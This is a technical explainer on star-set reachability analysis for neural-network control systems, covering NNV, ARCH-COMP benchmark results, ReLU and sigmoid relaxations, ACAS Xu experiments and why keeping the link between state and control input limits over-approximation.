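# Conservativeness of star-set verification tools on neural-network control benchmarks

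## Closed-loop verification and what "conservative" means

In a neural network control system, a neural network reads the state of a physical system, such as the position and speed of a car, and computes a control input, such as the acceleration to apply. Engineers train these networks by reinforcement learning or by imitating an existing controller, but neither method guarantees good behaviour in states that the training did not cover. Formal verification tools try to provide that guarantee by proving, from mathematical models of the physical system and the network, that no permitted starting state leads to a violation of a stated requirement. Many tools do this by computing a set that contains every state the system could reach. The computed set is nearly always larger than the true one, and a method is conservative when the excess is large.

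*NNV* (Tran, Yang and colleagues, 2020) presents one such tool, the Neural Network Verification toolbox from Vanderbilt University. NNV works mainly with star sets, which describe many states at once by a centre and a weighted sum of vectors. Much of the public evidence on how it handles control systems comes from the ARCH competition, held yearly by the workshop on Applied Verification for Continuous and Hybrid Systems. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) describes the rules for the category on neural network controllers. The organisers want to show what existing tools can do on a common set of problems, and they do not rank the tools. Every tool runs on the same server, and the code is public. The participants agree on the benchmarks in an open forum, and the report acknowledges that the resulting compromises may favour some tools. Each team also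 chooses its own settings for each problem, so results depend on tuning as well as method.

NNV settled 15 of the 23 instances in 2025, where an instance is one benchmark with one controller and one specification. That year's report explains the rest: "All other benchmarks were unknown due to the conservativeness of the approach." NNV did not take part the following year. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) records that four other tools ran on the same 12 benchmarks that year, with essentially unchanged verdicts. To judge whether conservativeness explains NNV's unknown results, one needs to know how much over-approximation a tool produces and how much each problem tolerates.

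### The loop

Control engineers call the physical system the plant. Its state x is a list of numbers, and a differential equation ẋ = f(x, u) gives the rate at which the state changes under the control input u. In the benchmarks the network does not act continuously. Every δ seconds it receives a sample of the state and computes an output, and this output stays constant until the next sample. Zhang, Ruan and Xu (2023), in *Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Control Systems*, write the motion of the plant during cycle number i as

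ẋ(t) = f(x(t), u(iδ)), for t from iδ to (i+1)δ.

One such cycle is a control step. Plant and network, each feeding the other, form the closed loop.

The problem definition includes holding the control input constant between updates, and leaving this out can change the verification result. The tool immrax assumes that the network updates the input continuously. In one benchmark, a controller must bring a pendulum into a given range of angles within half a second, and a simulated run under immrax's assumption misses the range. With the input held for 0.05 s at a time, the other four tools in the 2025 competition all proved that the pendulum reaches the range.

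The adaptive cruise control benchmark gives a more familiar picture. A car, the "ego" car, follows a lead car that suddenly brakes. Six numbers make up the state: the position, speed and acceleration of each car. Acceleration lags behind the command a_c according to

ȧ = −2a + 2a_c − 0.0001v²,

where the last term stands for air drag. The lead car's command is −2 throughout. The ego car's command comes from a network with five layers of 20 neurons, which every 0.1 s reads the set speed, the desired time gap, the ego car's own speed, the distance to the lead car and the relative speed.

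In the benchmark, the distance D_rel must stay at or above a safe distance D_safe = 10 + 1.4·v_ego for the next 5 s, or 50 control steps. This is much stricter than avoiding a collision, since D_safe is 52 m at 30 m/s. The lead car starts between 90 and 110 m along the road at 32 to 32.2 m/s, and the ego car starts between 10 and 11 m at 30 to 30.2 m/s, both with zero acceleration. These ranges define the initial set, and the requirement must hold for every state in it.

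A verdict on one instance therefore does not necessarily hold for the controller in general. Tran and colleagues had studied a harsher version in which the lead car's braking command was −5 and its initial speed was between 20 and 30 m/s. With a linear plant model, NNV found the system safe in the speed bands from 27 m/s upwards and unsafe in the lower bands tested.

### From reachable sets to a verdict

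The reachable set R(t) contains all states in which the closed loop can be at time t, over all allowed initial states and disturbances. One can picture it as a cloud that starts as the initial set and moves, stretches and bends with each control step. A simulation follows a single point of the cloud. No finite number of simulations covers all of it, and computing the cloud exactly is out of reach for most non-linear systems. Tools therefore compute an over-approximation, here written R̄(t), which is guaranteed to contain R(t). (Some authors, Zhang and colleagues among them, call the larger set the reachable set too.)

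The tutorial *Neural Network Verification in Control* (2021) explains how to use such sets to prove two basic kinds of requirement. A safety property requires that the system never enter an unsafe set of states, and the proof succeeds if R̄(t) misses that set at every time. A reach property requires that the system arrive in a goal set, and the proof succeeds if R̄ at the final time lies inside the goal. Both proofs are valid because R̄ contains R, so R also misses the unsafe set or lies inside the goal. In the cruise control benchmark, the unsafe states are those with D_rel < D_safe. R̄(t) must miss them between samples too, so a tool must enclose the motion during each control step as well as the state at its end.

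The inference does not run backwards. If R̄ overlaps the unsafe set, the overlapping states may all belong to the surplus, in which case the real system never visits them. A tool can consequently return three verdicts:

- *verified*, when it has proved the property;
- *falsified*, when it has proved a violation, for instance by exhibiting a starting state whose trajectory breaks the requirement;
- *unknown*, when it has done neither.

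Tran and colleagues describe how NNV reaches an unknown verdict. When the over-approximation shows a possible violation, the tool simulates the system from 1,000 random starting states. If any run violates the requirement, NNV reports the system as unsafe. Otherwise it returns unknown. An unknown verdict can therefore mean that the property holds but the computed set was too loose to prove it, or that the property fails but violations are too rare for the random runs to find.

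### Excess and margin

Conservativeness is the amount by which the computed reachable set R̄ exceeds the exact reachable set R. It comes from the computation, so a better method or finer settings can reduce it. Margin, the distance between R and the states that violate the property, depends on the system and the requirement, so improving the tool does not change it.

A plant with a single state shows how the two interact. Let the plant be ẋ = u, let the controller output u = −x (a stand-in for a network), and let a control step last 0.5 s. A state x at the start of the step becomes x − 0.5x = 0.5x at the end, so the true reachable set after one step from the initial set [1, 2] is [0.5, 1].

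Now suppose that a crude tool first works out the range of the control input, which is [−2, −1], and then combines every state with every input. The lowest value it finds is 1 + 0.5·(−2) = 0 and the highest is 2 + 0.5·(−1) = 1.5. It returns [0, 1.5], which overshoots the truth by 0.5 at each end. Here is what that set can prove about four requirements on x at the end of the step:

| Requirement | True of the system? | Margin | Excess on that side | Does the computed set prove it? |
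|---|---|---|---|---|
| x ≤ 1.6 | yes | 0.6 | 0.5 | yes |
| x ≤ 1.2 | yes | 0.2 | 0.5 | no |
| x ≤ 0.9 | no | none; the system exceeds the limit by 0.1 | 0.5 | no |
| x between 0.4 and 1.6 | yes | 0.1 below, 0.6 above | 0.5 at both ends | no |

The tool, the plant and the error are the same in every row. An excess of 0.5 still allows a proof for a limit of 1.6 but prevents one for a limit of 1.2. The second and third rows can't be distinguished from the computed set, although one requirement is true and the other false. The direction of the error also matters. The proof of x ≤ 1.6 would hold even if the lower end of the computed set were −100, whereas the requirement in the last row, which has the form of a reach property, needs precision on both sides.

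The same arithmetic applies in many dimensions when a linear inequality c·x ≤ d describes the safe states. The margin is d minus the maximum of c·x over the true set, and the excess is the maximum over the computed set minus the maximum over the true set. The proof succeeds exactly when the excess is no greater than the margin. Overestimation in other directions does not affect the proof at that moment, but it may affect later control steps.

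Cruise control fits this pattern, because D_rel − D_safe is a linear combination of the two positions and the ego car's speed. In the worst starting state, the cars are 79 m apart and the safe distance is 52.28 m, which leaves a margin of 26.7 m. Integrating the lead car's equations shows that even if the ego car ignored the braking and held 30.2 m/s, the margin would still be about 15 m after 5 s. If the network does no worse than that, a tool could be wrong by more than ten metres in this quantity and still verify the instance. All five tools verified it in 2025, but with such a large margin, success is weak evidence that a method is precise.

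CartPole is at the other extreme. A cart must balance a pole, and between 8 s and 10 s the cart's position, the pole's angle and its angular velocity must all be within 0.001 of zero, so even a perfect controller has a margin of at most 0.001. The control step lasts 0.02 s, so a tool has to carry its set through 400 steps before the requirement applies. Sasaki and colleagues suggest that such frequent steps may increase the conservativeness.

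### Estimating the excess

Because the true reachable set is unknown, researchers usually estimate it by dense simulation. Zhang and colleagues simulated a grid of 1,000 points, drew a convex hull around the states the system reached at a chosen time, and compared its area with the areas that several tools computed. On one benchmark with a sigmoid network, the hull had an area of 1.71, compared with 3.48 for their own tool, DeepNNC, 3.65 for Verisig 2.0 and 98 for ReachNN\*. On another benchmark, the hull's area was 0.303, compared with 7.77 for DeepNNC, 21 for Verisig 2.0 and 145 for ReachNN\*. Zhang and colleagues describe DeepNNC's areas as slightly larger than the simulated ones, which is hard to reconcile with the second benchmark, where DeepNNC's area was about 25 times the hull's.

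Methods can differ by far more than this. *Neural Network Verification in Control* compares six methods on one small linear plant with one network, and their error scores range from 12 to 654,556. The two methods with the worst scores bound the network's output separately and then pass those bounds to the plant, as the crude tool above does.

Simulated states lie inside the true set, however, and usually fall somewhat short of its extremes, so measuring against the samples alone overestimates both the excess and the margin. Using the samples' convex hull may instead underestimate the excess, because the hull can include states that the system never reaches if the true set is curved or hollow. Coverage also thins out quickly as dimensions are added. A thousand grid points give about 32 values per coordinate when two coordinates are uncertain, but only about three when six are, as in the competition's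 quadrotor benchmark. Area is also only a rough guide to whether a proof will succeed because, as explained above, the excess has to be small in the direction of the unsafe set, and area does not show where the excess lies.

*Contraction-Guided Adaptive Partitioning for Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2023) provides a mathematical alternative to sampling. It uses contraction theory, which studies how fast neighbouring trajectories approach one another, to derive rigorous bounds on the accuracy of one family of interval over-approximations. The derivation assumes that the network acts continuously, which simplifies the analysis, so the bounds do not transfer directly to a loop with held inputs.

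Another tool's proof is often the most informative evidence about an unknown verdict. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues report that simulations of the quadrotor looked correct but that JuliaReach was not precise enough to prove the property. CORA and CROWN-Reach both proved it, so the property is true and JuliaReach's failure came from its own imprecision under the settings used.

Simulations of the spacecraft docking benchmark appear to satisfy the property, but no tool proved it in 2025 or 2026. The benchmark limits the spacecraft's speed according to its distance from the target. At one corner of the initial set, the spacecraft is 99 m away and moving at 0.396 m/s, and the limit there is 0.403 m/s, so the margin is at most about 0.007 m/s. Simulating more states could lower this upper bound but could not establish a lower bound, so the benchmark may have no margin at all.

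## How star sets pass through a neural network

In every control step, a tool must enclose the outputs of the network and then the motion of the plant, and either enclosure can add excess. Each layer of a typical controller network multiplies its input x by a weight matrix W, adds a vector b, and applies an activation function to every entry of the result. Each entry and its activation function form a neuron. Many controllers use the rectified linear unit, ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which replaces negative numbers with zero. The operation Wx + b is affine, meaning linear apart from a constant shift, and a suitable set representation can capture its effect exactly. ReLU has a kink at zero, and the excess in the network's output enclosure depends on how a tool handles that kink.

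### What a star set is

Tran, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, in *Star-Based Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks*, applied star sets to neural networks in 2019, borrowing the idea from work on large linear systems. A star set ⟨c, V, P⟩ consists of a centre c, a matrix V whose columns are the basis vectors v₁, …, v_m, and a predicate P, which is a condition on m weights α₁, …, α_m. It contains all points

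x = c + α₁v₁ + … + α_m v_m, where the weights satisfy Cα ≤ d.

The weights α are called predicate variables. The inequalities Cα ≤ d define the predicate polytope, a region with flat faces, in the space of these weights. The centre and basis vectors map this polytope into the state space. The number of weights may differ from the number of state variables, and in practice it grows as the analysis proceeds.

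The original definition allows any logical condition as the predicate, which is why *Constrained Polynomial Zonotopes* (2020) lists star sets among the non-convex representations. NNV allows only linear inequalities, so its stars are always convex, meaning the straight line between any two points in a star stays inside it.

Several simpler shapes are special cases of star sets. In a box, the basis vectors point along the coordinate axes and each weight ranges freely between −1 and 1. A zonotope keeps the free weights but allows any number of basis vectors in any direction. Because the weights are free, a zonotope is symmetric about its centre, so it cannot be a triangle. A constrained zonotope adds linear equations Aα = b that the weights must satisfy. *Constrained zonotopes* (Scott, Raimondo and colleagues, 2016) proved that this addition is enough to describe every bounded convex polytope.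 Star sets can also describe every such polytope, with c = 0, the unit vectors as basis vectors, and the polytope's own inequalities as the predicate. Bounded star sets and constrained zonotopes therefore describe the same shapes and differ only in how they represent them.

### Maps and cuts without error

To push a star through Wx + b, substitute the definition of x:

Wx + b = (Wc + b) + α₁Wv₁ + … + α_m Wv_m.

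The result is a star with a new centre and new basis vectors, but the same weights, constrained by the same inequalities. Every point in the new star is the image of a point in the old one, so the step adds no excess.

Intersecting a star with the half-space h·x ≤ g adds one linear inequality on the weights. Substituting x = c + Vα into the half-space condition gives (hV)α ≤ g − h·c. The centre and basis vectors do not change, and the result is again exact.

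The square with corners (±1, ±1) can be written as the star x = α₁(1, 0) + α₂(0, 1), with both weights between −1 and 1. The map y₁ = x₁ + x₂, y₂ = x₁ − x₂ turns the basis vectors into (1, 1) and (1, −1), so the star becomes a diamond with corners at (±2, 0) and (0, ±2) and area 8. A tool that stores only boxes would have to enclose the diamond in a square of area 16. Keeping only the points with y₁ ≥ 0 adds the inequality α₁ + α₂ ≥ 0 to the star and leaves the right half of the diamond, which is a triangle. A zonotope can represent the diamond exactly, but not the triangle.

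One could also describe a polytope by inequalities on x itself. Cuts are then trivial, but maps can require a lot of computation. Scott and colleagues point out that when W maps the set into fewer dimensions, the amount of computation is exponential in the worst case. In a star, the inequalities apply to the weights, so a map doesn't change them.

To find the largest value of x₁ in a star, a tool must maximise c₁ + V₁α subject to Cα ≤ d, where V₁ is the first row of V. This is a linear program, which standard solvers handle well, but analysing a network may require solving thousands of them. For a zonotope, the same bound can be computed with a sum of absolute values.

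### The exact algorithm

ReLU acts on one neuron at a time, so a tool can too. After the affine step, the exact algorithm finds the lowest value l and the highest value u that the input x_i of neuron i takes in the star, and then does one of three things:

- If l ≥ 0, ReLU changes nothing and the star stays as it is.
- If u ≤ 0, ReLU sets x_i to zero everywhere, so the tool sets entry i of the centre and row i of the basis matrix to zero.
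- If l < 0 < u, the tool cuts the star along x_i = 0. It leaves the part with x_i ≥ 0 unchanged and sets x_i to zero in the other part.

Cuts and affine maps are exact, and setting a coordinate to zero is an affine map, so the union of the resulting stars is exactly the set of possible outputs. *Extending Neural Network Verification to a Larger Family of Piece-wise Linear Activation* (2023) shows that the method works for other piecewise linear activation functions.

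The square from above shows how splitting increases the number of stars. Applying ReLU to x₁ gives two stars, the right half of the square and a vertical segment on the line x₁ = 0. Applying it to x₂ splits each of these in two. The four results are the unit square with corners (0, 0) and (1, 1), two of its edges, and the corner at the origin. One star could describe this whole set, but the algorithm does not merge the four. Their weights still refer to the original inputs, so each star also identifies the inputs that lead to it. If a star overlaps the unsafe region, the tool can find every input that leads there.

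A network with N neurons can produce as many as 2^N stars, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for the 300 hidden neurons of the aircraft networks described below. Actual counts are far smaller, partly because of geometry. Each first-layer neuron switches on or off along a hyperplane in the input space, and 50 hyperplanes can divide a five-dimensional space into at most about 2.4 million regions, compared with 2⁵⁰ ≈ 10¹⁵ conceivable on-off patterns. A small input set meets only a few of these regions. In one of the 2019 experiments, the output set of a network with 300 hidden neurons consisted of 421 stars. But the number depends heavily on the network and the size of the input set, and the exact method ran out of time or memory on all five image classifiers in the same paper.

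### The approximate algorithm

To keep a single star, the approximate algorithm replaces the kinked graph of ReLU with a convex region around it. Over an input range [l, u] with l < 0 < u, the smallest such region is the triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). Three inequalities describe it:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ x, y ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l).

This is the triangle relaxation. For each neuron whose input can take either sign, the tool introduces one new predicate variable β to stand for the output. It sets entry i of the centre and row i of the basis matrix to zero, and adds a basis vector with a 1 in entry i and zeros elsewhere. The input was x_i = c_i + V_i α, where V_i is the old row i, so with k = u/(u − l) the triangle becomes three inequalities on the weights:

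−β ≤ 0

V_i α − β ≤ −c_i

β − k V_i α ≤ k(c_i − l)

The pseudocode in the 2019 paper has a different constant on the right-hand side of the last line, but the constant here follows from the rule in the paper's text. Neurons whose input has a fixed sign need no new variable and cause no error. In the worst case, a network with N neurons adds N variables and 3N inequalities to the star, so the star's description grows linearly with N, whereas the exact method may need exponentially many stars.

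The triangle is tighter than simpler enclosures. For a neuron whose input x ranges over [−1, 2], a zonotope encloses the graph in a parallelogram between the lines y = 2x/3 and y = 2(x + 1)/3. Interval arithmetic, which keeps only a lower and an upper bound for each quantity, encloses it in a box.

| Enclosure | Area | Possible y at x = −1 | Possible y at x = 0 | Possible y at x = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
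| Exact ReLU | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Triangle (star) | 1 | 0 | 0 to 0.67 | 2 |
| Parallelogram (zonotope) | 2 | −0.67 to 0 | 0 to 0.67 | 1.33 to 2 |
| Box (interval) | 6 | 0 to 2 | 0 to 2 | 0 to 2 |

The triangle is exact at both ends of the range, while the parallelogram includes negative outputs, which ReLU never produces. The triangle has area |l|u/2 and the parallelogram |l|u, so the parallelogram is twice as large for any range. DeepPoly, the "abstract domain" method in the 2019 comparison, uses the triangle's upper edge but only one of its two lower edges. In this example, the resulting area is 1.5 with y ≥ x, or 3 with y ≥ 0.

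### How errors combine across neurons

A network adds the outputs of many neurons, whose errors may cancel or accumulate. For example, ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) equals |x|, so its maximum over [−1, 1] is 1. Interval arithmetic bounds each term by 1 and therefore the sum by 2, although no x makes both terms large at once. In the star, the two new variables satisfy β₁ ≤ (x + 1)/2 and β₂ ≤ (1 − x)/2, with the same x in both. Adding the inequalities gives β₁ + β₂ ≤ 1, the exact bound.

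Expressing the two outputs in terms of a common x helps here, and both the triangle and zonotope representations do this. The triangle itself contributes little, because the zonotope has the same upper lines and also gives 1.

A second function shows the triangle's own contribution and its limits. Let f(x) = ReLU(x + ½) − ReLU(x − ½) on [−1, 1], which rises from 0 to 1 and is flat at both ends, like a control input that saturates. The true range is [0, 1]. The star gives [−0.125, 1.125], the zonotope [−0.375, 1.375] and interval arithmetic [−0.5, 1.5]. The star's range is too wide because it treats each neuron's triangle separately. At x = ½, it combines the highest value allowed for the first neuron, 1.125, with the lowest allowed for the second, 0, although the first neuron's true output there is 1. The exact algorithm would split the set at x = −½ and x = ½ and find [0, 1].

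Errors can also build up from layer to layer, because the triangles depend on the bounds l and u. If a tool uses the bounds [−2, 3] for an input that ranges over [−1, 2], the triangle's area is 3 instead of 1. Loose bounds can also make a neuron seem uncertain when its input never changes sign. Computing the tightest bounds that a star allows takes two linear programs per neuron, and these programs get larger with every layer. *Reachability Analysis of Sigmoidal Neural Networks* (Choi, Ivashchenko and colleagues) describes them as the main bottleneck of the star approach.

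NNV therefore avoids solving some of the linear programs. The version that Tran and colleagues released in 2020 first estimates each range from the ranges of the predicate variables alone, which is quick but ignores the other inequalities. *Verification of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using ImageStars* (2020), which extends stars to images, computes exact ranges only where a split may occur. This saves time without loosening the triangles, because a neuron that cannot change sign has no triangle. Current users can also give up precision through a setting called relaxFactor, which controls the share of neurons that get full linear programs, according to *Star Set Reachability*, documentation from VeriVITAL, the group behind NNV. The tool solves them for every neuron at 0 and relies on estimates at 1, so two runs of the same star method can produce different amounts of excess.

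### Sigmoid and tanh

Some controllers use sigmoid and tanh, which are smooth, S-shaped functions. These cannot be divided into a finite number of straight pieces, so the exact algorithm does not apply and every star-set tool has to over-approximate them.

Choi and colleagues enclose such a curve with straight lines chosen according to its curvature. Both functions are concave for x ≥ 0, so the chord between the two endpoints lies below the curve and every tangent lies above it. If the whole input range is non-negative, the star gets three inequalities, with the chord as lower bound and the tangents at l and u as upper bounds. For a non-positive range, the chord is the upper bound and the tangents are the lower bounds.

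If the range includes both signs, the rule uses four lines. Two parallel lines pass through the endpoints of the curve, with a slope equal to the smaller of the slopes at l and u. Two steeper lines then tighten the enclosure around the middle. For tanh on [−1, 1], the rounded inequalities are

0.42x − 0.342 ≤ y ≤ 0.42x + 0.342 and 0.85x − 0.088 ≤ y ≤ 0.85x + 0.088.

At x = 0, where tanh is zero, the parallel pair alone bounds the output between −0.342 and 0.342. Adding the steeper pair narrows this to ±0.088 and reduces the area of the enclosure from about 1.37 to 0.28. Methods restricted to one lower and one upper line per neuron, such as DeepPoly, cannot use all four lines.

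Choi and colleagues measured how much computing time this precision takes on image classifiers. They compared the original star method with a relaxed variant that keeps the same lines but finds bounds by substituting inequalities backwards through the layers instead of solving linear programs. The relaxed variant was 51 times faster on average, but the original verified up to 17% more images on networks trained on handwritten digits. The relaxed variant verified up to 40% more images than DeepPoly.

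### The ACAS Xu experiments

ACAS Xu is a set of 45 networks that advise an aircraft how to avoid another one. Researchers trained them to replace a large lookup table in a collision avoidance system. Each network has 5 inputs, 5 outputs and 6 hidden layers of 50 ReLU neurons. Each output is the score of one advisory, and the network recommends the advisory with the lowest score. A property specifies a box of inputs and a condition on the scores. Property φ3, for instance, requires that "clear of conflict" not have the lowest score for any input in its box. The networks are small by today's standards, but they were a common test for verification tools when the star method appeared.

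In 2019, Tran and colleagues tested 17 combinations of a network and a property, all of which the exact method proved safe. This allowed a clean test of precision, since any "unknown" from an approximate method had to come from its own excess. The approximate star method proved 14 of the 17, DeepPoly 6 and the zonotope method 5. The three failures of the star method all concerned property φ2. (Another version of the paper, in which Tran and colleagues include the proofs, marks two of those three as safe with identical running times, so the exact count is uncertain.)

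The zonotope method took about a tenth of a second or less per case, the approximate star method between 5 and 14 seconds, and the exact star method between 6 seconds and 25 minutes. The exact method ran on 90 processor cores and the approximate methods on one. Exact stars were on average 19 times faster than Reluplex, an earlier exact tool, but this advantage depends on the 90 cores. On a single core, one case took 790 seconds with exact stars and 653 with Reluplex. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021) notes that Bak and colleagues later proposed several engineering improvements to the exact method.

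The 2020 paper on NNV repeated the comparison on four cores, testing all 45 networks against φ3 and a further property, φ4. For each property, the exact tools found that 42 networks satisfy it and 3 violate it.

| Method | φ3: proved, out of 42 | φ3: total time (s) | φ4: proved, out of 42 | φ4: total time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact star | 42 | 1,371 | 42 | 470 |
| Approximate star | 29 | 52 | 32 | 19 |
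| DeepPoly | 10 | 72 | 0 | 7 |
| Zonotope | 2 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| ReluVal | 42 | 416 | 42 | 27 |

(For DeepPoly on φ3, the text of the paper gives 19 instead of 10.) The approximate star method clearly beat the other single-pass enclosures, but it left 13 true instances of φ3 and 10 of φ4 unproved. The 2019 sample, where it proved all 11 instances of φ3, seems to have been easier than the full set. ReluVal splits the input set and uses bounds that take less computation, rather than precisely enclosing one large set. It settled every case faster than exact stars did, and on φ4 it took only 8 seconds longer in total than the approximate star method.

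Tran and colleagues also searched for the largest image disturbance for which they could prove that a classifier's output stays the same. On a network with 5 hidden layers and 140 neurons, approximate stars certified disturbances up to 0.0048, compared with 0.0046 for both DeepPoly and zonotopes. Exact stars reached 0.0058 before running out of memory. The three approximate methods gave identical values on networks with one hidden layer and differed only on deeper ones. This fits the view that the choice of enclosure matters more when errors pass through several layers.

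### From one pass to a loop

For a small ReLU network on its own, conservativeness depends largely on computing time. The approximate star method often adds little enough excess that it can still prove a property. When it cannot, the exact method can remove the excess entirely, provided the number of stars stays manageable. Running both methods also shows how much excess the approximate one added, a comparison that is rarely possible for a closed loop.

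The ACAS Xu tests were unusually favourable to the networks, however, because each analysis started from a known box and passed through the network once. A proof of φ3 covers a single recommendation and does not show that the two aircraft stay apart. But in the cruise control benchmark, the network's outputs affect its later inputs over 50 control steps. Any overestimate in one pass widens the input to the next, which makes the triangles larger and lets more neurons take either sign.

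The exact method helps much less here. Tran, Cai and colleagues extended both star algorithms to closed loops in *Safety Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Reinforcement Learning Control*. But the exact version needs each control step to produce stars, and a non-linear plant turns them into curved sets. NNV therefore offers exact analysis only for discrete-time linear plants with piecewise linear networks. This excludes even the cruise control benchmark, whose drag term makes it non-linear. Where exact analysis applies, the number of stars grows with each step. If every star split in two at each control step, a single star would become about 10¹⁵ after 50 steps.

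In a closed loop, the tool must also keep track of which output belongs to which state. None of the ACAS Xu tests measured this, because they only required the tool to bound the scores. Without this information, the tool overshoots like the crude tool in the one-state example, however precise its set of network outputs.

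## Keeping the link between state and control input

A controller stabilises a plant because its output depends on the state. For example, a braking controller commands hard braking when an obstacle is near and gentle braking when it is far. If a tool computes the sets of possible distances and commands correctly but does not record which command goes with which distance, its next set must include the states reached by a car that is close to the obstacle and brakes gently. The real system never does this, but the tool has to carry those states through all later control steps.

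### A stable loop that looks unstable

Consider a plant whose single state moves 20% further from zero in every control step, and a controller that pushes it back:

x(k+1) = 1.2x(k) + u(k), with u(k) = −0.9x(k).

Substituting the controller into the plant gives x(k+1) = 0.3x(k), so the loop is stable. If x starts between −1 and 1, the set of possible states has radius 1, and each step multiplies the radius by 0.3. A tool that treats x and u as independent starts from radius r, finds that 1.2x lies within ±1.2r and u within ±0.9r, and adds the two ranges to get a new radius of 2.1r.

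| Control steps | Radius with the link kept | Radius with no controller | Radius with the link dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| 2 | 0.09 | 1.44 | 4.41 |
| 5 | 0.0024 | 2.5 | 41 |
| 10 | 0.000006 | 6.2 | 1,668 |

After ten steps, the set computed without the link is about 270 times as wide as it would be with no controller. Without the link, the tool in effect treats the control input as a disturbance, so the worst case pairs the state x = 1 with the input 0.9, which the controller produces only at x = −1.

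Stronger control makes this worse. With u = −1.2x, the true state reaches zero in one step, while the computed radius grows by a factor of 2.4 per step. In general, for a plant x(k+1) = ax(k) + u(k) with u(k) = −gx(k), the true radius changes by a factor of |a − g| per step and the computed radius by |a| + |g|. If the plant is unstable without control, |a| is greater than 1, so the computed set grows for any gain g.

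A more precise analysis of the network would not help, since the range ±0.9r is already exact. Shorter control steps do not help either. When the earlier plant ẋ = u with u = −x starts from radius 1 and runs for 5 s with control steps of 0.5 s, the true radius falls to 0.001 while the computed radius rises to 58. With steps of 0.1 s, the computed radius reaches 117.

### One set of weights for states and inputs

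Star sets can keep the link because the network analysis does not discard the weights of its input. In the example, the state is x = α, with α between −1 and 1, and the controller's output is u = −0.9α, with the same α. The next state is 1.2α − 0.9α = 0.3α, which is exact. A tool that loses the link represents the output as u = −0.9β, with a new weight β between −1 and 1, so the computed next state, 1.2α − 0.9β, ranges from −2.1 to 2.1.

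The same calculation works for any linear plant x(k+1) = Ax(k) + Bu(k). Let the state set be a star with centre c and basis matrix V, and let one star of control inputs have centre c̃, basis matrix Ṽ and predicate P̃. Tran and colleagues showed in 2019 that the next state set is the star

⟨Ac + Bc̃, AV + BṼ, P̃⟩.

The formula adds the two basis matrices column by column, so each weight moves the state and the input together. It uses the control star's predicate because that predicate contains all the inequalities of the state set, plus the constraints that the exact algorithm added at the ReLU neurons. P̃ therefore describes exactly the states that lead to the commands in this star. Repeating the calculation for every control star and taking the union gives the exact next state set.

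In *Safety Verification of Neural Feedback Systems Based on Constrained Zonotopes*, Zhang and Xu prove corresponding results for constrained zonotopes, including when the network analysis is approximate. In that case, the triangle relaxation introduces new weights for the uncertain neurons. The state does not depend on these weights, so its basis matrix gets a column of zeros for each one, and the two matrices can again be added. Zhang and Xu also note that the "trivial idea" of computing Ax and Bu separately and adding the two sets gives a conservative result.

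A ReLU version of the example allows the two sources of excess to be compared. The network u = −0.9·ReLU(x) + 0.9·ReLU(−x) computes exactly −0.9x, but the triangle relaxation encloses each neuron separately. With shared weights, the computed range of the next state is ±0.45, while the true range is ±0.3. If the tool restarts from the computed interval at every step, the radius after ten steps is 0.0003, so the loop still appears stable. The relaxed range of u is ±0.9, which is exact, but passing it to the plant separately from the state again gives ±2.1. In one step, the triangles add 0.15 to the radius and losing the link adds 1.8.

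### Links between the state variables

A plant with several state variables has further links, such as the one between position and speed. NNV's exact method for linear plants keeps these links too, but the approximate method that Tran and colleagues proposed in 2019 does not. After each control step, the approximate method encloses all the computed stars in their interval hull, the smallest box that contains them, and starts the next step from that box. It still keeps the link between state and input within each step, because the network's output uses the weights of the box. However, the box discards any relation between the state variables that earlier steps created.

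Zhang and Xu's test plant, a double integrator, can show what this costs. Its input is an acceleration that changes the speed x₂, which in turn changes the position x₁:

x₁(k+1) = x₁(k) + x₂(k) + 0.5u(k), x₂(k+1) = x₂(k) + u(k).

Let u = −0.4x₁ − x₂ stand in for the network, and let both variables start between −1 and 1.

| What the tool keeps | Radius of x₁ after 1 step | After 10 steps |
|---|---|---|
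| all links | 1.3 | 0.0015 |
| the link between state and input, with a new box after every step | 1.3 | 1.25 |
| no links | 2.7 | 9,628 |

Boxing loses nothing in the first step because the initial set is already a box, but after that it prevents the computed set from shrinking. The tool could therefore prove that the position stays within ±1.3, but never that the system settles at zero. The growth caused by repeatedly enclosing a set in a simpler shape is called the wrapping effect. It is far milder here than the loss of the link between state and input, but it can still prevent the tool from proving that the system reaches a small goal set.

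### What the experiments measured

Before it adopted star sets, the Vanderbilt group analysed networks with polyhedra. That method also computed the exact output set of a ReLU network, but it could not carry the relation between states and control inputs into the plant analysis. Because polyhedra and exact stars are both exact inside the network, comparing them comes close to isolating the effect of keeping that relation.

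Tran and colleagues made this comparison in 2019 on an emergency braking system with a linear plant. A car approaches a stationary obstacle, and its state consists of distance and speed. At each control step, which lasts 1/15 s, a network trained by reinforcement learning computes the braking force. A second network then converts force and speed into an acceleration, so a tool must keep the link between force and speed even before it analyzes the plant. The car started 97 to 97.5 m from the obstacle at 25.2 to 25.5 m/s. The polyhedron method and interval arithmetic produced sets that were too wide to be useful after only two control steps. The approximate star method's error, measured as the largest distance between a computed bound and the exact one, was almost zero for the first 45 of the 50 steps and very small for the last five.

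This is strong evidence that the link matters. It is only weak evidence that boxing is harmless, because the initial box was just 0.5 m by 0.3 m/s and 50 steps cover only 3.3 s. The plant also suits boxing. Without feedback, boxing would not widen the bounds on distance or speed, so any excess must come through the braking command.

The safety requirement in this test compares the time to collision with the time the car needs to stop under full braking. Tran and colleagues checked it using separate ranges for distance, speed and acceleration, which again drops the links between them. They still proved the car safe for 60 steps. Any overestimation introduced in a final check affects only that check, because no later control step starts from its result.

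They then raised the initial speed until the proof failed, and found safe speeds of up to 26 m/s for starting distances of 90 to 100 m and up to 4 m/s for 10 to 20 m. These speeds are only lower limits on what the controller can handle, because the search stopped at failed proofs rather than violations, though the paper describes the result as the entire safe region.

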